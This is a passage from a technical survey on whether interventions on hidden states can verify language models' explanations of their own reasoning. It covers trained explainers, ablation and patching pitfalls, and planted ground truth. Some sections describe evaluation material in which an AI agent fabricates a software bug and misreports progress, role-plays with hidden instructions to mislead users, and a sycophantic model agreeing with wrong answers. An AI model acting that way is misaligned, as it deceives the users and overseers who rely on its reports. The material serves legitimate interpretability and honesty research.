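Li and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, released in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. They intervene on a target model and train an explainer model to describe the results. Suppose the target is given "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers, and outputs "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" with the same list, then patch the hidden state at one token position in the Rome run into the same position in the Paris run. The output sometimes changes to "Italy" and sometimes stays "France".

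To get enough cases in which the output changes, they patch several layers at once. They divide Qwen3-8B's 36 layers into four blocks of nine, average the Rome states over one block, and write that average into every layer of the block. The labels correctly record what this edit did. But the target would be unlikely to produce the same state at nine layers in a row, so the labels are weaker evidence about what the ordinary state at any one layer contributes.

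The explainer receives a question that contains the Paris prompt, the patched token and the layers. It also receives the averaged Rome state, which the researchers insert at the explainer's input as though it were a word. It has to reply with a sentence stating that the most likely output would change to "Italy", or that it would remain "France". Training adjusts the explainer to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\text{explainer}}(E \mid q)\big]$$

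where q is the question and E is the correct sentence. The penalty is about 0.7 if the explainer gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The formula rewards the right sentence however the explainer arrives at it.

A second task changes the prompt rather than hidden states. The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and record whether the target's answer changes and to what. The explainer sees the question with the hint and predicts the result of removing it. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right about both whether the answer changed and what it was without the hint.

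| Target | Explainer | Patched state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Comparison with the untrained scores makes training look more impressive than it is. The researchers roughly balanced changed and unchanged outcomes, so an explainer that knew the target's usual answer and always predicted no change would be right about half the time. By comparison, 54.1 is a poor score and 64.0 a modest one. The trained explainers do much better at the narrower task of predicting whether the output changes. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen3-8B scored 80.2 and Llama-3.1-8B 73.9 on a measure that weights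 both outcomes equally. Always giving the same reply would score about 33.

### What the gap between explainers shows

In all four comparisons, the trained copy of the target beat the other trained model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, which they define as a model's ability to learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, uses a stricter definition, under which the model must be able to reach internal variables that an outsider couldn't reliably recover from its behaviour. An explainer that did well only because it resembles the target could meet the first definition but fail the second.

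Good evidence suggests that an explainer does better when it resembles the model it explains. In a third task, the explainer received a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. The earlier Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states are very similar, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B (77.0 against 76.2, within the margin of error), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On a harder version that used entire hidden states and a different scoring scale, the two Llama models scored 49.3 and 49.7, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

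The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed a conversion step because its hidden states contain more numbers. It scored 12.6 on the harder version when the conversion started from random values, and 33.8 when the researchers first fitted it to line up the two models' states. So part of what looks like self-knowledge comes from the explainer not having to convert another model's hidden states.

Translation can't explain most of the gap in the patching task, though. A Qwen3-8B explainer trained without the Rome state still scored 59.9, compared with 64.0 when it had the state. It did better without the state than Llama-3.1-8B did with it. This test is a control like the input-only baselines in the work on implanted thoughts, and it shows that the explainer gets most of its score from the text of the question. The explainer may be drawing on its own processing of the Paris prompt, which would closely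 resemble the target's.

The gap is largest for removed hints when Qwen3-8B is the target. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Llama-3.1-8B would often reach a different answer. In a closely related experiment by Guo and colleagues, the correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. An explainer that used this strategy would have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, but it would be recomputing the answer, not reading the hidden states that originally produced it.

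The advantage seems to disappear when the questions are more varied. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The researchers turned such results into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves, and separate copies on the same number of questions about the other model.

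Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Even after training, neither clearly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had read only the conversation. Li and colleagues found privileged access in the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues say they are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more data to learn its general habits before any inside information helps. Another possible reason is that recomputing works for a one-letter answer but not for a tendency that shows up across 30 long responses.

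### Is it still a self-report if the target stays frozen?

Li and colleagues train only the explainer and leave the target model unchanged. Even when both start as Qwen3-8B, training makes the explainer a different model, so its explanations describe the model it was before training. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they consider explaining an existing model more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation. The distinction matters to a user who wants to know why the model they are using gave an answer, because training a model on explanations can also change its answers.

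Guo and colleagues measured this. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing a hint, using labels from the model as it was before training, and added a penalty for changing its answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(E \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the loss from before. In the second, $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to each answer y, KL measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so on questions where the trained model behaved differently from the original, the researchers could check whether its explanations matched its own behaviour or the original's.

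Every label described the original model, but the explanations matched the model's current behaviour in 79% of these cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals of user requests. Without the penalty, the pattern reversed. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the new model's behaviour explained it correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the new model itself, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to predict.

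In another test, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented science, but trained it to explain only its answers to real questions. It explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. It can't have memorised those explanations, since it had never seen any. But it could still have produced them by recomputing its answers, because it had learned the nonsense answers and could give them again without the hint.

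These results make it more reasonable to call the trained model's sentences self-reports. It is less clear why the explanations still match the model's behaviour as that behaviour changes. Guo and colleagues propose that this requires labels that stay mostly consistent with the model's current behaviour, and in one experiment the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the labels were consistent. But the effect grew when they raised the learning rate, which moved the model further from its labels, and they report this as evidence against their explanation.

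### Why training on interventions uses up the test

Agreement between a model's report and an intervention is informative when the model hasn't been trained to produce that agreement. If a model says it got to 8 by way of "spider", and a swap to "ant" then produces 6, the result supports the report because the swap could have shown it was wrong. Once researchers have rewarded a model for sentences that match the outcomes of patches, a match on the next patch mostly shows that the training worked. The patch is still a sound test of whether the target uses a state, but it no longer provides independent evidence about where the explainer's sentence came from.

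Holding out some examples doesn't solve this, because the explainer can learn regularities that hold for the whole family. In the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt lists the permitted answers, and patching at the token for the original answer in layers 8 to 15 changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases. An explainer that had learned only that these patches usually change the output would predict whether it changes with about 96% accuracy in these cases, without learning anything about capitals or hidden states. Li and colleagues balanced the data to limit such shortcuts, but this one remained.

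A better check uses a kind of intervention that was not used in training. Guo and colleagues did this with their patching experiment, since their training labels came from removing hints. The correlation between a patch's effect on the answer and its effect on the explanation rose from 0.20 before training to 0.89 after, so training on one kind of intervention changed the result of another.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with the answer the model gives when there is no hint, which is the answer the explanation has to name. When they patched states from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, this answer and the explanation changed together. When they patched in the opposite direction, the two effects were unrelated. This comparison is noisier because the patched words differ between the two prompts, but it makes the 0.89 seem like weaker evidence of one shared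 mechanism.

Karvonen and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from varied prompt edits to hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its moral judgement. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the judgement did change and in 9% of those where it didn't. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 on a broader set of benchmark questions. Success on one family of interventions evidently doesn't reliably predict success on others.

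A held-out test would be harder to pass by guessing if it included interventions with surprising results. In the Jacobian-lens experiments, swaps between countries usually worked, while swaps between number words failed. A model that relied on general knowledge would predict success for both. If a model trained only on patches between capitals could predict which swaps would fail, that would be much better evidence that it had learned something about its own processing. Researchers would also have to keep those swaps out of later training for the test to remain independent.

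Li and colleagues give similar practical advice. They regard trained explanations as a quick way to learn about a model's internals, but say people must always check them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Training what a model would say if someone interrupted it

In the work described so far, models are trained to make their reports match their behaviour, but training the reports can also affect the behaviour. If a model reasons with the same states it uses to report, teaching it to say something different about a situation might change what it does there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with counterfactual reflection training.

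The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, cut off each transcript at a random point, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and it wrote a reply applying the relevant ones to the task. They then deleted the principles and trained the model on the reply alone. They never trained it to continue the task better, and they did not interrupt it during the tests.

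They used two tests, which another model scored from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The first had 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and created one by editing the code. The tested model had to write a progress summary, and scored 0 for openly admitting the fabrication. In the second, 100 short role-plays gave the tested model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more work. It scored 0 for refusing and telling the user about the instruction.

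After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens while the model read the test prompts. The researchers selected the words of this kind that had increased most (176 for the first test and 63 for the second) and ablated their directions in both the original and the trained model.

| | Original | Original, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
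|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged. The second result is weaker than it looks, because only about a quarter of the difference between the models depended specifically on these directions. The ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, more than half of what it had gained, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10. This reduced the trained model's lead from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of what the training changed must lie elsewhere.

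Even the first result has another possible explanation. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda warns that ablating a word's direction while a model writes may simply stop it from saying the word. A model that can't easily write "honestly" or "truth" might be less able to admit to a fabrication, whatever it had concluded beforehand. The original model's unchanged score doesn't rule this out. The improvement came mainly from more outright admissions, so the original model probably made fewer of them, leaving fewer for the ablation to prevent. Ablating the directions only while the model reads the prompt, and not while it writes, would help to separate the two explanations.

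Nanda also considers the training result weak evidence for the paper's theory, because various theories of how language models work could have led to the same experiment. The behaviour might have improved after training on any text about honesty. A useful comparison would be to train on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks. If behaviour improved just as much, there would be little reason to think the model was using states tied to what it would say in that particular situation.

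A small replication shows that a model trained on reflections can behave differently from what they describe. *Inoculate or reflect*, an online article, describes a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to praise users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. It agreed with 52.23% of wrong answers. After training on reflections about what should matter in such exchanges, it agreed with only 1.78% of them, but it also disputed 54.3% of correct answers, up from 13.2% in the model before any of this training. The experiment used one model and one training run. Still, if the retrained model said it had rejected an answer because it had checked the arithmetic, its low rate of agreement with wrong answers would seem to support that explanation, but its frequent rejection of correct answers would be strong evidence against it.

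## When does an intervention give the wrong verdict on a report?

An intervention can make a true report look false, because the answer may stay the same after researchers remove a step that the model used. It can also make a false report look true, because the answer may change exactly as predicted even though the model never used the step. Most published cases come from work on models' components, where nobody asked the model to explain itself. The same errors affect tests of reports because those tests use the same edits.

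### True reports that look false

#### When either of two pathways is enough

Suppose a model can answer the spider question in two ways. It can identify the animal and look up its legs (s), or it can use a memorised link between webs and the number 8 (m). Write 1 for a working pathway and 0 for an ablated one. If either is enough, the answer is

$$y = \max(s, m)$$

where 1 means that the model still says 8.

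| Ablated | s | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised link | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither ablation has an effect on its own, but together they have the full effect. A model that reports "I worked out that it was a spider" gives an incomplete account, but it did use the step it names. A researcher who ablated only that step would wrongly conclude that the model had made the step up.

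The same four results also fit a different model, where the memorised link is a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this case with a toy equation, y = x + f, where f is zero when x has its normal value and otherwise supplies the missing amount. In an ordinary run the backup contributes nothing, so "I worked out that it was a spider" is a complete account and "I remembered that web-spinners have eight legs" is false. Ablation can't distinguish these two models, even when researchers ablate both pathways, so they also have to measure what each pathway contributes in an ordinary run.

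McGrath and colleagues made that measurement in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much each layer directly promoted the model's chosen token, before and after replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then promoted the token more, and late MLP layers, which normally suppress it, suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary training text, and found the repair imperfect and noisy.

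More recent evidence suggests that much of this isn't a backup switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* studied true-or-false judgements in four models. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees, and measured the contribution E of other units further on:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

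Here λ is the dose, which is 1 in the ordinary run and −1 when the signal is fully reversed, and "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at the doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. A backup that switched on would have stayed flat and then risen. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, which means they oppose the core all the time. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers had picked units whose output words concerned truth or falsity.

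A counterweight causes a milder error than a backup because it hides only part of a step's contribution, while a full backup would hide all of it. Suppose "spider" adds 5 to the score for 8, and a counterweight that responds to "spider" subtracts 3. Removing "spider" removes both effects, so the score falls by 2. That is the step's correct net effect, but it understates the step's direct contribution of 5.

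Researchers can expose either problem by removing the named step while holding everything after it at its original value, or by removing the suspected substitute as well. The joint removal needs a control in which they remove the substitute along with something irrelevant. Even then, they can only test substitutes they have thought of. Aswal and colleagues point out that the same doubt applies to removing latent thoughts.

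#### When later layers rebuild the step

The model may also recompute the step after it is removed. Removing "spider" at one layer leaves "spins webs" in the prompt, and attention can retrieve those words at a later layer. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes a more general mechanism, in which natural hidden states lie in separate regions ("basins") and successive layers pull a disturbed state back into one. If so, later layers undo a small edit, but a larger one may move the state into a different basin.

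The clamp experiment on the J-space suggests that later layers copy concepts from one part of a hidden state into another. Such copying could restore a concept that researchers had removed.

Researchers can test for other copies of the concept by repeating the removal at every later layer and position. If the answer now changes, the model needs the concept somewhere. But the result doesn't show that it needed the original copy, and making this many edits is more likely to damage the model. Reading the concept's strength at later layers after a single edit is less disruptive, though it may miss a copy in another format.

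#### When the edit catches only part of the concept

GPT-2 can complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. It names Mary as the recipient, using information about which name came first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) both looked for this information with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the answer a hypothesis predicts.

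Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction for each attention head in the layer where the information appears. Each changed 0% of answers to the predicted name. The two most important heads together changed less than 20%, while a direction in the attention layer's combined output changed about 48%. Testing the heads only one by one would have led to the wrong conclusion that the layer didn't carry the information.

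An intervention can give the wrong verdict partly because of how its effect is scored. Counting only changed answers doesn't distinguish a head that contributes nothing from one that contributes a third of the effect. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, one direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed only 4.2% of its answers. Researchers should therefore also record the scores the model gives each possible answer.

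A concept can also be spread over several positions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) used pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching the whole state at either word alone in an early layer moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's output about half as far as patching every position in that layer.

Researchers can try to fix this by patching more heads, positions or directions together and checking whether the effect appears. But the more they patch, the less they know about what information they moved. For example, copying a whole layer from a question about ants carries over "ant" along with everything else the layer encodes about that question.

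#### When the phrase became the wrong direction

A direction that makes a model write "four" isn't necessarily the one it uses to calculate, which may be why swapping number words failed in the J-space experiments. Some concepts may not correspond to a straight direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model's estimate of a numerical average and found that its hidden states for different values lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one value to another gave outputs far from the intended ones, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

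Testing the direction on a question where it should work will reveal if it never works, but not if it works for only some questions. Such partial failure is a real risk, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 used one representation to state a passage's language and another to write in that language.

### False reports that look true

#### When the edit breaks the model

Editing a hidden state can produce one that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though both numbers came from natural states. They prove that exhaustive patching of this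 kind leaves the natural range for nearly every shape that range could have, and find that three common intervention methods also leave it in practice.

An intervention that moves a hidden state outside its natural range isn't necessarily harmful. Grant and colleagues call the change harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it sets off computation that the model doesn't normally perform. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a randomly steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. This rules out only an exact match, so the difference could still be trivial. The size of the difference matters more. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that larger edits move states further from the natural ones and degrade the model's general ability.

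*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a clear case of an edit that only seems to remove a fact. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for new questions. If the model had reported that it recalled Paris as the capital of France, and someone had assumed it did so in these neurons, the test would have seemed to support the report.

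Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons' values were typically about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and zero was far outside their range. So they probably held nothing specific to Paris. They could still have held something that all the questions share, such as "this is about capitals", because values from other capital questions would leave that unchanged. Testing a report about such shared information would require values from questions on a different subject.

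#### When the edit carries the answer

In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that required the model to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took 12 neurons' values from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and patched them into the two-step question. With patches of this kind, three small models ranked the intermediate answer above the right one in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

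Yavuz's patch may not show that the neurons hold the intermediate step, because Simba is the answer to the donor question and Yavuz copied the values from the last token, where the model was about to say it. The patch may have carried the model's preparation to say "Simba" rather than the information that the character is Simba. Values from an unrelated chain also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons hold only the intermediate step. A better test would replace Simba with a character from another story and check whether the model gives the answer that belongs to that character.

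Training a direction makes the problem worse. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that this training can produce a direction that simply returns the other fact's answer, which would work in any model that gives answers. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a warning sign that requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole:

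$$e(\text{whole}) \approx e(\text{part}) + e(\text{rest})$$

In the film-review task, patching the entire final state moved the verdict by exactly the difference T between the two reviews. Patching a single trained direction moved it by 3T, so the rest of the state must have offset about 2T of that effect. Training usually rewards any increase in the effect, so it finds directions that leave out the offsetting part of the state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to move the verdict by T, most of the excess disappeared.

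A part that has a larger effect than the whole is therefore no better as evidence of how the model works, and comparing the two takes little compute. The comparison can't rule out that a direction carries only the answer, though, because such a direction could still have a modest effect. To test for this, researchers can use the same direction with several questions. An "ant" direction should change the number of legs to 6 and the animal's class to insect, but there is no reason to expect a direction that means "6" to change the class.

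#### When the patch wakes an idle pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a stranger failure, in which a patch gives the predicted answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units, and outputs a weighted sum:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero.

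Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The original states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the patched state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch changed the second unit because the first unit differed between the two runs.

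A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2's task with Mary and John. Patching a trained direction in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer had slightly the opposite effect (−8%). The check was to split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights map to zero and a part that they pass on. If the direction were sound, the second part should have had nearly all of the effect by itself, but its effect was only 13.5%. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained (127.5% out of 140.7%).

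Wu and colleagues reply that the check can reject good directions. In the toy network, they apply it to the third unit, which does carry the signal, and only 20% of the effect survives, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the direction at its shortened length after the split. Scaled back to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, it gives the full 5, and so does the misleading direction. The example is a poor test of the check with or without rescaling, because the toy network has a single output. Only one direction can affect that output, so the check ends up at that direction whichever one it starts from.

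Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that natural states vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a sound direction may well include some of that variation. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden units would make the misleading direction the genuine one. But they consider the distinction firmer in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result needs little explanation, because the patch changed only 4.2% of answers.

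Liu and Chen (2026) made the dispute testable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in four models. These pathways do nothing on any benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which successful patches relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when individual units were pushed outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successes with trained directions relied mainly on the planted pathways.

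Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones didn't help find these cases. Liu and Chen score a detector by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. A better test holds every later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that took individual units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

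Planted pathways show that an intervention can give the wrong verdict, but not how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had trained to avoid the part of the state where the real signal probably lies. Swapping along a direction chosen in advance is probably much safer than swapping along a trained one, because the direction hasn't been optimized to find a pathway that gives the desired answer.

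#### When several accounts fit

Even a flawless set of interventions may not single out one account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to say whether exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried two candidate algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network so that every intervention had the predicted effect. Starting instead from the network, they found 85 parts that did the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

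A report that described either algorithm would therefore have passed. Larger networks had more alternatives, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Real language models differ greatly from these networks, but Yavuz found a related ambiguity in them by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In some chains, patching the full group changed the model's preference. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce that change alone in 3 of 10 such chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B.

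Researchers can make any account fit if they allow any mathematical translation between hidden states and steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% agreement on the Mary-and-John task with language models whose weights were random. Allowing only straight directions prevents this, but the result then depends on an assumption about how models store information.

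Méloux and colleagues point out that a single true account may not be necessary if the aim is to predict or control the model. A single account matters more to a user who wants to know what the model did, though some ambiguities are harmless. If every account of the spider question that has not yet been ruled out includes "spider", a report that names it is safe even if the accounts differ elsewhere. Where accounts disagree about the reported step, researchers can look for an intervention for which the accounts predict different results, but they can't rule out an account that nobody has proposed.

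### When the answer and the report disagree after the edit

Suppose researchers swap "spider" for "ant" in a model's hidden states, and the model answers that the animal has 6 legs but still reports a spider. The report may be correct, because the swap may have carried "6" directly and left "spider" intact. Using the same edit with a question about the animal's class would help show whether the model made up its report from the question. If the model now answers "insect", the edit did change the animal, which casts doubt on the report of a spider.

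An intervention may also affect the report too little to change its text. Eftekharizadeh therefore measures probabilities as well and checks, in a fixed order, whether the edit worked as intended, whether it shifted the probabilities more than its control did, and whether the written explanation changed. A good result at one stage can't make up for a failure at another. The probabilities can shift without changing what a user reads, so unchanged text doesn't show that the edit had no effect.

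In the opposite case, the model still answers 8 after "spider" is swapped for "ant", but reports an ant. It may be describing a copy of the concept that plays no part in the answer, so its report is a poor explanation. Or the answer may have depended on that copy until the edit, when a backup took over. Then the original report was true, and the new one is wrong only about the edited run. Making the swap while also disabling the suspected backup should change the answer to 6 if the backup had taken over, but not if the copy plays no part in the answer. Both explanations assume that the edit was no longer active while the model wrote its report.

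### Telling a bad report from a bad edit

A swap that changes nothing is the hardest result to interpret. Suppose researchers try a swap on 100 questions like the spider question, and the answer rarely changes to the predicted one. Two more runs can narrow down the reason. In one, they copy the whole hidden state at the same place from a question about the substitute animal. In the other, they apply the original swap to 100 different questions where earlier work has shown that models depend on the animal. The table shows how many answers changed as predicted in three invented outcomes.

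| Edit | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap along the named direction | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole state, same place | 4 | 85 | 85 |
| Same swap, questions where it should work | 80 | 6 | 80 |

In outcome A, even intervening on the whole state has no effect, so the researchers have picked a place that no longer matters or never did. They have learned nothing about the report and should look elsewhere, using fresh questions for the final test. In outcome B, the place matters, but editing the direction fails even in cases where it should work. The edit is therefore bad, and the result again doesn't show whether the report is right.

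Outcome C counts against the report. The place affects the answer and the direction works on other questions, but swapping the step named in the report barely changes the answer here. The report could still be correct. The model may already have turned the animal into a number, so the whole state carries "6" and the swap came too late. Swapping at an earlier layer would test that. The model might also represent the animal differently for this kind of question, or rebuild it later. Researchers can test what each explanation predicts, and the case against the report gets stronger as those predictions fail.

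A successful swap needs the same scrutiny, with different tests. The researchers should check that swapping the direction has no more effect than swapping the whole state, that a swap of the same size to an irrelevant concept doesn't change the answer, and that the same direction gives the right new answers to other questions about the animal. An edit that broke the model, carried the answer itself or activated a dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce 6 legs, "insect" and the right number of wings, so agreement across several questions is much better evidence than a larger effect on one.

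## Can the tests be tried where the true reasoning is known?

Trying the same swap on several questions makes a wrong verdict less likely, but it doesn't show how often wrong verdicts happen. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know whether the report is true. They can create such cases by planting a cause or an intermediate step in a task or model. In concept injection, they plant a single thought, and in Eftekharizadeh's prompts, the expert's opinion is a planted cause. To test reports about reasoning, researchers have to plant a step together with its consequences.

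### Counting a test's mistakes

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train two copies of a model to reach the same answers by different steps and confirm that the training worked. A correct account of one copy's steps is therefore false for the other. The researchers collect 100 true and 100 false reports, swap hidden states to test each one, and count how many of each kind the test accepts.

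| | Test accepts | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **True reports** | 80 | 20 |
| **False reports** | 10 | 90 |

The test wrongly rejects 20% of the true reports and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. Researchers need both rates, because a test that accepted everything would never reject a true report.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, graded seven existing tests of explanations roughly as follows. They gave one version of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another version the false fact that London is. Both should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should rate "because Berlin is the capital" above "because London is" for the first version. Random guessing would get this right half the time.

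No test beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. One test replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes. On fact-checking, it ranked the true explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B and 28% with Gemma 2 9B. Two other tests had success rates close to zero, probably because their coarse scores produced ties, which counted as failures, and not because they ranked false explanations higher.

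These tests edit text, so the results don't measure the error rates of interventions on hidden states. They do show that a reasonable-sounding test can fail when it is checked against known reasoning. Planting facts can fail too. In the analogy task, the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly true explanation than to the false one in under half of cases, perhaps because the planted facts conflicted with well-known ones. If the planting didn't work, the labels "true" and "false" are unreliable, and so are the error rates based on them.

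A more secure method is to train the algorithm into the network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to match known algorithms internally, and trained the parts outside each algorithm not to affect the output. That should remove the backup pathways that make ablation misleading. They built these models to grade methods for finding mechanisms. To grade tests of reports, researchers would need a similar model that could also describe its own reasoning.

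### What happens on the next move when a hidden bit changes?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task where an edit has exactly one correct consequence. The model tracks a position on a grid of four squares, and each move leads to a neighbouring square. The final square depends only on which moves occur, so the researchers call it the visible coordinate. The state also includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. Move Q followed by move T leads to the same square as T followed by Q, but with the opposite bit.

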